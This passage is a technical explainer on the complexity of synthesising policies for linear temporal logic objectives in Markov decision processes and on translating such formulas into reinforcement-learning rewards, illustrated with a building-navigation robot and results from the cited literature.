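The impossibility holds for a sample size fixed in advance, and letting the learner choose when to stop does not remove it in general. In the mirror-image environments, such a learner can keep trying until it sees an exit. It then stops with probability 1 and is always right, although nobody can say beforehand how long it will take. In the building with two level parking bays, there is no exit to see, however long the learner waits. If it ever stopped and announced a policy there, it would sometimes do the same in a building with a very slight slope, after the same uneventful samples. By the argument already given, a small enough slope would then make it wrong too often in one building or the other. A learner whose guarantee holds in every building must therefore sometimes go on sampling forever.

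The theorem also does not exclude learning in the limit, where the learner never stops and the values of its policies converge to the best achievable value. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can do this for all LTL formulas. Palasamudram and colleagues, who start from the impossibility of PAC guarantees, prove that it is possible with probability 1. Their result does not conflict with the lower bound because it does not limit how many samples the learner needs to reach a good policy.

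Finally, the lower bound counts observations and not computing time, so the theorem is not an NP-hardness result.

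## The cost of computing a policy when the environment is known

If the robot's operator provides the complete transition table with exact probabilities, sampling is unnecessary, but computing a policy still takes time. That time grows polynomially with the size of the environment and, in the worst case, doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, roughly like 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of n symbols. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) gives an algorithm with this running time and proves that no algorithm can avoid the double exponential.

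### From formula to policy

The standard method has five steps. The notation 2^O(n) means 2 to the power of some constant times n.

| Step | Result | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Translate the formula | Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | 2^O(n) states |
| 2. Remove the harmful non-determinism | Deterministic or limit-deterministic automaton | 2^(2^O(n)) states |
| 3. Combine with the environment | Product MDP | Environment states × automaton states |
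| 4. Find the accepting end components | Set of target states | Polynomial in the product |
| 5. Maximise the probability of reaching them | Optimal policy | Polynomial in the product |

In step 1, the automaton tracks which parts of the formula must still come true, and n parts have about 2ⁿ combinations. In step 2, the deterministic automaton must track every state the nondeterministic one might be in, and k states have 2ᵏ subsets.

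Step 4 is a graph search. The algorithm splits the product into strongly connected parts, in which every state can reach every other, and deletes each action that might lead out of its part. It repeats this until nothing changes. Each remaining part that contains a cycle is an end component, and the algorithm keeps the accepting ones.

Step 5 can use a linear program, as *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) describes. The program has one variable x(s) for each product state s, fixed at 1 in the targets and never negative elsewhere. For every state s outside the targets and every action a, it requires

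x(s) ≥ Σ P×(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The smallest values that meet all these constraints are the maximum probabilities of reaching a target. For a robot on the landing whose only route runs past the stairwell, the constraint is x(landing) ≥ 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, which gives 0.99.

Value iteration is a common alternative. It starts with 0 everywhere outside the targets and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the highest expected value that any action gives. It can be very slow when transitions have low probability. In the mirror-image environment for F h, the value of the start state after k rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so with p = 10⁻⁶ it takes about 4.6 million rounds to reach 0.99. It is also impossible to tell from the values alone how far they still have to rise. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore use bounded value iteration, which also computes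 an upper estimate and stops when the two are close. The upper estimate can get stuck at 1 in an end component outside the targets, because each state there has an action that leads only to states in the component, whose estimates are also 1. Merging each such component into a single state beforehand prevents this.

Small probabilities do not slow down a linear program as they do a learner. A probability of 10⁻¹² adds about 40 binary digits to the program's input, whereas a learner needs more than two trillion samples to handle it at δ = 0.05.

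### A short formula with an enormous automaton

The second exponential is harder to see than the first. Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork (2026) show it with a standard family of examples in *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata*. In the robot example, each room has an n-bit number. A run begins with a list of room numbers separated by #, followed by $, one more room number, and then # forever. The formula is true if the room named after $ is on the list.

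The central part of such a formula can be written as

F( # ∧ Xⁿ⁺¹ # ∧ ⋀ᵢ [ (Xⁱ 0 ∧ F($ ∧ Xⁱ 0)) ∨ (Xⁱ 1 ∧ F($ ∧ Xⁱ 1)) ] ),

where i runs from 1 to n and Xⁱ means i nested X operators. It requires some entry on the list to agree, digit by digit, with the number after $. The length of the formula grows only with n².

A deterministic automaton reads the list before it reads the room after $, so its state has to record the whole set of rooms listed so far. If one list contains a room that another doesn't, naming that room after $ makes the formula true for one list and false for the other, so the automaton must be in different states after the two lists. There are 2ⁿ rooms and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of rooms, so the automaton needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states.

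| Digits n | Rooms | Deterministic states, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

A nondeterministic automaton can guess which entry will matter and remember only that one. For five digits, a few hundred states are enough.

### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis gave an algorithm that runs in time |M|² · 2^(2^O(n)), where |M| is the size of the MDP, improving on a triply exponential one. They also proved that the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, which means that it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. This lower bound applies to every method, including those that do not build an automaton, and does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. For some constant c > 0, no algorithm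 solves all instances of combined size m in time O(2^(2^(cm))).

The proof turns an MDP into a game between the agent and chance that simulates a computation with 2ⁿ memory cells. The agent picks some of the moves, and the others are random. After each move, the agent must write out the memory one cell at a time. The MDP is far too small to check 2ⁿ cells, so it draws a random cell number and has the agent repeat that cell's contents. The formula checks that the answers agree with one another and with the rules. Both the formula and the MDP have size proportional to n, because a cell number has only n binary digits.

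If the agent has a winning strategy, it can play honestly and satisfy the formula with probability 1. If it has none, it has a tiny chance of losing each game, because the random moves may match a perfect opponent's or a spot check may reveal that the agent cheated. The formula requires the agent to win infinitely many games in a row, so the agent satisfies it with probability 0.

The best satisfaction probability in these instances is therefore always 1 or 0. Accepting an approximate answer does not make them easier, since even a very rough approximation would distinguish 1 from 0. Rare transitions do not cause the difficulty either, because every random transition has probability 1/2. With 1,000 chance states, sampling each one 16 times reveals all the possible transitions with probability above 0.95, and knowing these transitions is enough to determine whether the answer is 1 or 0. The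 instances are very easy to explore but take an extreme amount of computation to solve, the reverse of the three-state environments behind the sample lower bound.

Simpler LTL problems take much less computation. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any run makes a formula true, and Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, all of which can be solved in exponential time. Satisfiability is in PSPACE because an algorithm can search the exponentially large nondeterministic automaton for a suitable cycle without storing all of it. PSPACE also contains the problems for an MDP without randomness, where the agent only has to find one good path, and for a Markov chain, where the agent has no choices to make. The extra exponential appears when the agent's choices alternate with random outcomes, because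 the agent must then have a good response to every outcome.

Checking a policy can be much easier than finding one. Fixing a policy with finite memory turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis show how to test whether a Markov chain satisfies a formula with probability 1. Their test takes time linear in the size of the chain and singly exponential in the size of the formula.

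### What keeps the cost down

The worst case requires a long or intricate formula, and Courcoubetis and Yannakakis remark that specifications "tend to be short". The formula for the robot's full job, GF *office* ∧ GF *charger* ∧ G ¬*stairs*, needs an automaton with only three states. In a building with 10,000 states, the product has at most 30,000 states.

The size of the automaton depends on the type of formula as well as its length. Suppose the robot has to patrol 20 rooms, visiting each one infinitely often. An automaton with 20 states is enough, because it can check for the first room, then the second, and so on, and start again after the last. If the robot only has to visit each room once, in any order, the automaton must track which rooms have been visited, which takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million. If the robot has to visit them in a particular order, the automaton needs only 21 states.

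*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) reports automaton sizes from Spot 2.15, a recent version of the translation library. One of its test families, adapted from a worst-case construction by Kupferman and Rosenberg, has formulas whose length grows like n log n. These are the sizes for one formula in that family, with n = 3.

| Automaton | States |
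|---|---|
| Nondeterministic | 1,381 |
| Deterministic, built from the nondeterministic one | 6,454 |
| Deterministic, built directly from the formula | 7,559 |
| Smallest deterministic | 6,207 |

With the smallest of the deterministic automata, the product for the 10,000-state building could have 62 million states. This is large but feasible, though the doubly exponential growth soon makes larger members of the family infeasible. By contrast, Duret-Lutz and colleagues found that a set of 76 formulas collected from the literature was "not very challenging" for the translators.

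Specifications for hardware and software controllers can be harder. Duret-Lutz and colleagues used Spot to check which of 959 formulas from a synthesis competition belong to the obligation class. It failed on 296 of them because of a 60-second time limit or other errors. Classifying a formula differs from translating it, but both require building automata, so the failures suggest that their size is a practical problem for nearly a third of this collection.

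Obligation formulas have the advantage of translating to deterministic weak automata, in which the cycles within each strongly connected part are either all accepting or all rejecting. Algorithms can minimize these automata in polynomial time, and in the tests by Duret-Lutz and colleagues minimization added almost nothing to the running time. But the worst case can still occur, since the family in the table consists of obligation formulas. It can occur even for finitary formulas. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) points out that one proof of the doubly exponential bound uses a language that is both a safety and a guarantee property.

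Limit-deterministic automata help with step 2. Safra's construction, the classical way to make a Büchi automaton fully deterministic, is reputedly very hard to implement efficiently. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis avoided it with a simpler construction that leaves some non-determinism at the start of a run. In *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018) translate formulas directly into deterministic Rabin, limit-deterministic or nondeterministic automata, also without Safra's construction. The first two types can still be doubly exponential in size. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis explain that no algorithm can build limit-deterministic automata in much less than doubly exponential time, because steps 3 to 5 would then solve the whole problem faster than its lower bound allows.

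Kini and Viswanathan showed in 2015 that limit-deterministic automata are only singly exponential for LTL formulas that have no U inside a G and apply negation only to atomic propositions. These small automata can decide whether any policy has a positive chance of success, but they don't always give the right maximum probability. For example, a small automaton for the room-list formula guesses the relevant room while reading the list. If the list contains all 32 rooms and the room after $ is drawn at random, the true probability is 1, but the guess is right with probability only 1/32. An automaton that gives the correct probability in every MDP must postpone such guesses, so it may need to store the whole list.

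Removing operators from the logic does not always lower the complexity. *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013) considers a logic with neither X nor U, for which deciding whether some policy satisfies a formula with probability 1 is still 2EXPTIME-hard.

### What makes the problem harder

So far the environment has been a table with one row for each state and action. Engineers often describe an environment by its variables instead. A building with 20 doors, each open or shut, takes 20 variables to describe but has over a million combinations of door positions. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is then exponential in the length of the description. Littman proved in 1997 that for such descriptions it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether some plan reaches a goal with a given probability, so even the simple objective F *office*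 can take a long time to plan for. For long formulas, describing the environment by its variables doesn't change the complexity class, because a doubly exponential running time multiplied by a singly exponential factor is still doubly exponential.

Suppose instead that a person in the building can open and shut the doors to obstruct the robot, which must satisfy its formula whatever the person does. This problem is called reactive synthesis, and Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that it too is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL. The work after translation is harder than it is for an MDP. With a Rabin condition, an MDP takes polynomial time, but Emerson and Jutla proved that deciding the winner of a game against an opponent is NP-complete. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) notes that limit-deterministic automata are also no longer sufficient. An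 opponent can wait until the automaton has made its guess and then do what the guess excluded. Obligation formulas are easier, because algorithms can solve games on weak automata in linear time.

Partial observation increases the difficulty most. In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives only limited information about the current state. For example, the robot might know that it is in a corridor but not which side of the fire door it is on. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that it is undecidable whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. No algorithm can answer this question for every such environment, even with unlimited computing time.

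The proof needs only the case in which the agent observes nothing. A plan is then a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and the environment becomes a probabilistic automaton that reads the sequence. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts some sequence with more than a given probability. Approximation does not help, because the problem remains undecidable even when it is known in advance that either some plan succeeds with probability above 0.99 or every plan succeeds with probability below 0.01. An algorithm that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find a good one if one exists, but if none exists, it never reaches a length at which it can rule one out.

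For general LTL objectives, partial observation makes even simpler questions undecidable. Parity conditions are another acceptance rule that can express every LTL formula. Under partial observation, no algorithm can decide whether some policy with unlimited memory satisfies a parity condition with probability 1. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Tracol proved that this question becomes EXPTIME-complete if the policy may use only finite memory. The same restriction does not make the best probability computable, because a plan that reaches a goal can stop after finitely many actions and so already needs only finite memory.

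### From a fast learner to a fast planner

The sample-complexity theorems do not account for any of this computation, and even their sample counts do not show the full dependence on the formula. Yang and colleagues' proof that finitary formulas are learnable treats the size of the component that tracks the formula as a constant, but that constant can be extremely large for a finitary formula with a doubly exponential automaton.

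Existing learners solve planning problems directly. The algorithm of Perez and colleagues keeps an estimated model of the environment and computes an optimal policy for it in every round. Palasamudram and colleagues run bounded value iteration at every stage. A different kind of learner might seem able to find a good policy by trial and error without solving a planning problem.

A simulation argument shows that no learner can be efficient in every case if computing a policy for a known environment is intractable. Suppose a learner runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment, the length of the formula, 1/ε and 1/δ. Someone who has the full transition table can simulate the environment, train the learner on it, and take the policy it outputs. The learner would therefore provide a polynomial-time method for planning in a known environment.

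On the hard instances of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, the planner can run the learner once for every possible sequence of random draws, which takes exponential time. At least one run produces a policy with a positive satisfaction probability if and only if a winning policy exists. Checking each policy against the formula is a Markov chain problem and also takes at most exponential time. The procedure would therefore solve a 2EXPTIME-complete problem in singly exponential time, which is impossible.

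The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The learner's running time must be polynomial in the length of the formula. If the formula is fixed, planning is already polynomial in the size of the environment, and there is no contradiction.
- The policy must be something the planner can check. A policy whose memory holds polynomially many bits qualifies, but one with unlimited memory may not.
- The learner's guarantee must cover the hard instances. No learner has a PAC guarantee for all environments and a non-finitary formula, but the argument also applies to learners that rely on knowing p_min, because p_min is 1/2 in these instances.

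A learner without a worst-case guarantee is not affected and may do well on the short formulas that people usually write.

The same simulation extends the undecidability result to learning under partial observation. Suppose a learner could compute how many samples it needed from p_min and the size of the environment, and then output a near-optimal policy with finite memory. Running it on a simulator would decide whether a good plan exists, which no algorithm can do. Knowing p_min is therefore not enough for a PAC guarantee when the agent cannot see the full state, even when the objective is just to reach a goal.

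## Translating formulas into rewards

Most methods for learning LTL objectives translate the formula into rewards so that existing reinforcement learning algorithms can be used. This works only if the policies that maximise the reward also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. Under the usual reward schemes, they do so only when a parameter, such as the discount factor, is close enough to 1, and how close depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. In 2024, Le and colleagues found a translation without such a parameter, but it comes with no bound on how long learning takes.

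### The standard recipe

Alur and colleagues describe the usual approach as attaching rewards to the transitions of the product MDP and running a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. The simplest scheme gives a fixed positive reward whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and no reward otherwise.

Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for every product state s and action a. This number estimates the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes a in s and acts optimally from then on. After each observed step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm updates it:

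Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)).

Here α is a step size, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Q-learning is model-free, meaning it does not estimate the transition probabilities. With γ below 1 and suitable step sizes, its estimates converge to the correct discounted values, but this does not guarantee that those values rank the policies in the right order.

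### Why discounting picks the wrong route

Suppose the robot has to reach the office only once (F *office*), but the routes have changed. The stairwell route succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot at the bottom of the stairs. The fire door on the detour is open only one step in a hundred. Always taking the detour is the better policy because it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

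As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, a discounted learner values a run that first reaches its target at step k at γᵏ. Counting from step 0, the stairwell is worth 0.9 and the detour is worth

0.01 + 0.01 · 0.99γ + 0.01 · (0.99γ)² + … = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99γ).

With γ = 0.99 this is only 0.50. The detour has a higher value than the stairwell when γ exceeds about 0.9989. Rewarding every step after the delivery, instead of only the first, divides both values by 1 − γ, so the threshold stays the same. If the door is open with probability p, the condition for the right choice is 1 − γ < p / (9(1 − p)).

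| Chance that the door is open | γ must exceed about |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.988 |
| 0.01 | 0.9989 |
| 0.001 | 0.99989 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999999 |

So for every discount factor γ below 1, there is a building in which the learner prefers the stairs. Setting γ extremely close to 1 as a precaution takes a lot of computation. Even when the probabilities are known exactly, the standard guarantee for value iteration is that each round reduces the error by a factor of γ, so a tenfold reduction can take about 230 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 230,000 at γ = 0.99999. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* states that most algorithms for discounted values also become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1.

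### Why frequent rewards mislead

Even a γ very close to 1 can lead to the wrong policy. Hahn and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to the robot, which now has to charge infinitely often and never fall. One routine carries no risk of falling and brings the robot to a charger at every second step. Alternatively, the robot can dash past the stairwell to a bay where it can charge at every step, but the dash succeeds only with probability p.

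With one point per charge, the safe routine earns 1/2 per step on average and the dash earns p. A learner that maximises average reward will therefore choose the dash whenever p is above 1/2, although the safe routine satisfies the formula with probability 1. Discounted learners with γ near 1 make the same choice. The reward depends on how frequently the robot charges, but the formula requires only that it charge infinitely often.

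The first scheme of this kind, which Sadigh and others proposed in 2014, had a further problem. It used Rabin automata, whose acceptance condition can consist of several alternative pairs, and defined a separate reward function for each pair. Suppose the robot has to stay forever at either of two chargers without falling. From the hall, it reaches either charger with equal probability. If it leaves a charger, it is equally likely to end up in the hall or at the bottom of the stairs. It should stay at whichever charger it reaches first. But a learner with rewards for only the first charger will leave the second to try again, which reduces its probability of success from the hall from 1 to 2/3. The same happens with rewards for only the second charger. Hahn and colleagues avoid this by using limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have a single set of accepting transitions covering both chargers.

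### Ending the run by chance

Hahn and colleagues also solved the frequency problem by replacing the reward for each accepting transition with a small chance of ending the run. They choose a number ζ between 0 and 1 and add a final state t to the product. At every accepting transition, the run moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. The learner's task is to reach t. The learner can simulate this random move itself, so it does not need to know the environment's transition probabilities.

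A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1, because the chance of surviving n tosses is ζⁿ. How often the transitions occur no longer matters, so the safe routine is worth 1 and the dash is worth p. However, a run with only k accepting transitions also reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ, even though it violates the formula. Let V(π) be the satisfaction probability of a policy, R(π) its probability of reaching t, and f(π) the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final component. Then

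V(π) ≤ R(π) ≤ V(π) + (1 − ζ) · f(π).

It is enough to compare deterministic memoryless policies on the product. There are finitely many of these, so there is a positive gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. When (1 − ζ) · f(π) is smaller than this gap for every policy, no inferior policy can achieve as high an R as the best one, so maximising R also maximises V.

The required ζ depends on f and on the gap, which both depend on the unknown probabilities. Suppose the robot has to charge infinitely often and must commit itself to one of two chargers. It reaches the distant one with probability 0.9 and can then use it forever; otherwise it gets stuck on the way. The nearby one breaks for good with probability r after each charge, so relying on it satisfies GF *charger* with probability 0. Yet the chance of reaching t before it breaks is

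(1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ + ζr).

For ζ = 0.99 and r = 0.001, this value is 0.91, and the learner chooses the charger that is certain to break. It chooses correctly only if ζ is above about 0.991 for this r, or above 0.99999 for r = 0.000001.

If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 is correct in theory, because R(π) can equal 1 only when V(π) does. In practice, R(π) for a worse policy can be too close to 1 for a learner to detect the difference. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with two chains of states. One has accepting transitions all along it but leads to a dead end, while the other has none until it reaches an accepting component. With ζ near 0, Q-learning assigned the two chains equal values after 20,000 episodes, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. As ζ increased, the success probability jumped from 0.5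 to 1. The estimated value of the dead end fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

In their experiments, 19 of the 21 models have a maximum satisfaction probability of 1, so the results mostly cover the case where the choice of ζ matters least.

### Two discount factors

Reaching t is an undiscounted objective. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that Q-learning without discounting can get stuck at values of 1 inside an end component, as the upper estimates in bounded value iteration can. Discounting removes this problem but makes the agent prefer the quick, risky route again.

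Their solution is to discount accepting and non-accepting states differently. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and has discount factor γ_B. All other states give no reward and have a discount factor γ much closer to 1. More precisely, γ_B is a function of γ such that

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1.

Suppose a run returns to an accepting state forever, with n other steps between visits. At each visit its value is

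(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γⁿ).

If the n steps between accepting visits are not discounted, the value is exactly 1. The condition on the two discount factors makes the discounting over those steps negligible in the limit, so the value tends to 1 for every n. A run with only k accepting visits has a value of at most 1 − γ_Bᵏ, which tends to 0. The value of every policy therefore tends to its satisfaction probability, and beyond some threshold γ′ the policy with the highest value is optimal for the formula. In the proof, γ′ has to be large enough that every value is accurate to within half the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies, a difference the learner does not know.

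Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these settings, the robot that has to reach the office chooses the detour as long as the fire door is open more often than about once in 11,000 steps. A patrol with 100 non-accepting steps between visits has a value of 0.91 even if it never fails, and one with 1,000 such steps has a value of only 0.50. The learner would then prefer a much quicker patrol that succeeds with probability 0.6. The two test environments were far from these limits, since both were grids of 20 cells in which no outcome had a probability below 0.1.

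The two schemes are more similar than they look. Alur and colleagues show that a learner can replace several discount factors with the largest one and a chance of ending the run. Here, a run would end at each accepting state with probability 1 − γ_B/γ, much like the coin toss of Hahn and colleagues. Other variants discount only the steps that give a reward. Alur and colleagues describe one by Hahn and others, and Le and colleagues describe another from 2023, called eventual discounting. Both remove the penalty for waiting at the fire door, but the remaining parameter still has to be large enough for the environment.

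Users of these schemes must therefore guess a value. Alur and colleagues report that the usual heuristic is to set ζ to a large default. *Mungojerrie* (2021) describes a software tool with several built-in reward schemes and warns that one may produce sub-optimal policies. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) calls the existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical because it is unclear how to choose their key parameters and because they need so many samples.

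### Which translations can exist

Alur and colleagues asked whether a better design could work without the threshold. They allow rewards to depend on the past through a reward machine, a finite automaton that follows the run and outputs a reward at each step. An ordinary reward machine reads the environment's states, so its design can depend on the building, while an abstract reward machine reads only the labels, so the same machine can run in any environment. A translation preserves optimality if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities are.

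| Translation | Objective | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| To a reward machine with discounted reward | Reachability or safety | No |
| To an abstract reward machine with average reward | Reachability or safety | Yes |
| To one abstract reward machine with average reward for all environments | GF *b* | No |
| To discounted reward by a robust step-wise reduction | Safety | No |

The proof of the first result resembles the detour example. Suppose some reward machine and discount factor were correct for F *office* whatever the probabilities. In a building where the stairwell route always succeeds and the fire door never opens, the machine must give the stairwell route a higher total reward, by some margin m. If the building changes slightly, so that the door opens with a tiny probability and the stairwell route fails with a tiny probability, the detour becomes the better policy because it satisfies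 the formula with probability 1. But the robot will very probably still be waiting at the door when discounting has made all further rewards negligible compared with m. The two totals have hardly changed, so the stairwell route still earns more reward. This argument does not require the machine to be finite, so it rules out every discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history.

Average reward avoids the problem because no finite delay affects it. For reachability, the machine gives 0 until the run reaches the target and 1 at every step afterwards. The long-run average is 1 if the run reaches the target and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the satisfaction probability. Swapping the two rewards handles safety. In the office example, the detour has an expected average reward of 1 and the stairwell 0.9, however rarely the door opens.

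Recurrence is harder to translate. Suppose a single abstract machine with average reward were correct for GF *charger* in every environment. Charging at every step would have to earn a higher average than never charging, and because a finite machine has only finitely many simple cycles, there is a fixed margin m between the two. A robot that charges once, does something else for N steps, and repeats this forever satisfies the formula with probability 1, but for large N its average can be within m/2 of the average for never charging. A gamble that lets the robot charge at every step with a probability just below 1, and otherwise strands it, will then earn a higher average, although it is less likely to satisfy the formula. Adjusting the machine doesn't help, because another environment can always have a larger N.

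The last result concerns reductions that also change the environment, as Hahn and colleagues do when they add the state t. In a step-wise reduction, each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the real one, plus random choices that the learner can make itself. Such a reduction is robust if, for every ε, there is an ε′ such that every ε′-optimal policy in the new environment becomes an ε-optimal policy in the real one. Robustness matters because learners usually find only near-optimal policies.

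Alur and colleagues use the parked robot again to prove that no robust step-wise reduction turns safety into discounted reward. The robot should stay put in the level building but back out at once in a building altered by a tiny error r. The reduction does not depend on the probabilities, so it changes both buildings in the same way, and the two environments it produces also differ by at most r in each probability. Discounted reward is robust to such small differences, so for small r, an optimal policy for the new version of the altered building is near-optimal for the new version of the level one. If the reduction were robust, that policy would also be near-optimal in the original level building. But the policy must be optimal in the altered building, so it makes the robot back out. In the level building, the robot then falls every time, so the policy is not near-optimal there.

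The schemes of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues are consistent with these theorems because no single parameter value is correct for every set of transition probabilities, even though each set has a correct value.

Alur and colleagues left four questions open:

1. Can reward machines with average reward express every LTL objective, if their design may depend on the states, actions and labels of the environment?
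2. Is there any optimality-preserving step-wise reduction from LTL to rewards that does not depend on the transition probabilities?
3. Is there a robust reduction to discounted reward if each new step may use an unlimited number of real ones?
4. Can any algorithm learn all LTL objectives in the limit?

### A reward machine that remembers transitions

Le and colleagues answer yes to the first question. They first show that the machine's memory is necessary. If the robot should deliver exactly once and the reward depends only on the current transition, then waiting at the charger forever after one delivery earns the same long-run average as waiting there without ever delivering. No such reward can distinguish these two policies, even if the designer knows every probability.

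Their construction starts from the accepting end components of the product MDP. Rewarding every step inside one would also reward a robot that waits at the charger forever. They therefore look for what they call simple accepting components, which permit exactly one action in each state. Every accepting component contains a simple one. One can find it by deleting surplus actions one at a time, always keeping a path to an accepting state, and discarding the states that become unreachable.

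For the robot's full job of delivering, charging and never falling, a simple accepting component prescribes these actions:

| Location | What is due | Prescribed action |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Office | Take the detour |
| Office | Charger | Return |
| Hall | Charger | Go to the charger |
| Charger | Office | Leave |

A robot that follows the table visits all four pairs infinitely often with probability 1. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step in the component until the robot deviates from the prescribed action, and 0 forever after that. A robot that waits at the charger therefore loses all future reward.

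To build this machine, the designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. If the designer doesn't know which are possible, the machine records every product transition it has observed and searches this record for simple accepting components. It gives a reward of 1 while the robot follows the actions prescribed for such a component. If the robot deviates, the rewards stop, but they can resume when the robot discovers a new transition, because the record has then changed.

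The partial map can be wrong for a while. Before the robot's first fall, passing the stairwell looks safe, so the map may prescribe it and the machine may reward it. But a robot that keeps passing the stairwell will eventually fall, and its rewards then stop for good, so its long-run average reward is 0 regardless of how much it collected before the fall.

Le and colleagues prove that the expected average reward A(π) of a policy π satisfies A(π) ≤ V(π). A run with average reward 1 must settle in what looks like a simple accepting component. The run repeats the same actions in the same states infinitely often, so all their possible outcomes occur with probability 1, and the component is therefore a true one. They also prove that for every policy π there is a policy π′ with A(π′) ≥ V(π). The policy π′ copies π until the run reaches a true simple accepting component and then follows the prescribed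 actions.

Together these facts imply that the best average reward equals the best satisfaction probability V*. If A(π) is within ε of the best average reward, then V(π) ≥ A(π) ≥ V* − ε, so π is also ε-optimal for the formula.

The machine can be very large because it has a separate state for every possible record of observed transitions. A product with 100 possible transitions can require 2¹⁰⁰ records. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine is only about as large as the automaton.

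### From average reward to a learning algorithm

A translation to average reward is useful only if some algorithm can maximise average reward. The existing convergence proofs assumed that the agent can get from any state to any other, or something similar, and reward machines typically violate these assumptions. For example, a robot that can never earn rewards again cannot return to an earlier state of the machine.

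Le and colleagues therefore solve a sequence of discounted problems, for which PAC algorithms exist. In round k, they run such an algorithm with these settings:

- discount factor 1 − 1/k
- accuracy 1/k
- failure probability 1/k²

As γ approaches 1, a memoryless policy's discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, tends to its average reward. Since there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, a positive gap separates the best average reward from the next best. In late enough rounds, the errors are smaller than this gap, so every successful round outputs an optimal policy. The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail and every policy from some round onwards is exactly optimal.

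With the simple reward machine for F *office*, the discount factor passes the threshold of the detour example in round 892. If the door opened once in a million steps, this would take about nine million rounds. The algorithm doesn't need the threshold as an input, because its discount factor eventually exceeds every number below 1. But a user who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether the discount factor has passed it yet.

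This result answers the fourth question of Alur and colleagues, on learning in the limit. The reward machine also answers the second question, because adding its state to the environment turns its output into ordinary rewards, which is a step-wise reduction. (The machines of Le and colleagues remember actions as well as states, which goes slightly beyond the original definition.) The third question, about discounted reward, is unaffected.

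None of the impossibility results applies to the reduction by Le and colleagues. The theorem on discounted reward machines rules out any single discount factor, but they use an infinite sequence of discount factors. The theorem on GF *b* covers machines that read only labels, while their machine reads the states and is built for a particular set of states and actions. Their reduction is robust, but the average-reward objective it produces is not robust to small errors in the probabilities, so the reduction gives no PAC guarantee.

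Palasamudram and colleagues object that the discount factors are unrelated to the structure of the environment, so the proof gives little insight into when optimal policies will appear. They also point out that Le and colleagues did not implement the method. Palasamudram and colleagues' own algorithm does not use rewards.

### Recent work on average reward

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, published in final form in March 2026, gives a more practical method for a narrower problem. It assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other under some policy, or a slightly weaker condition, and it covers only absolute liveness formulas, which are formulas φ that are equivalent to F φ. Unlike G ¬*stairs*, GF *charger* and FG *charger* qualify, because adding any finite beginning to a successful run leaves it successful.

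Under these assumptions, the best policy satisfies the formula with probability either 0 or 1, so there is no trade-off between a quick route and a reliable one. A naive product with the automaton can still contain states from which there is no return. The method uses a reward machine built to prevent this, then applies Differential Q-learning, a model-free algorithm for average reward. The method learns from a single run without resets and has a convergence proof. It can also maximise a second, ordinary reward among the policies that satisfy the formula. In experiments, it reliably found optimal policies without resets, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

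Shao's thesis still uses Q-learning on the product but focuses on reducing the number of samples needed. One of its techniques is counterfactual imagining. Because the learner knows the automaton, it can use a single observed step in the building to work out what would have happened if the automaton had been in any other state, and update its estimates for all the states.

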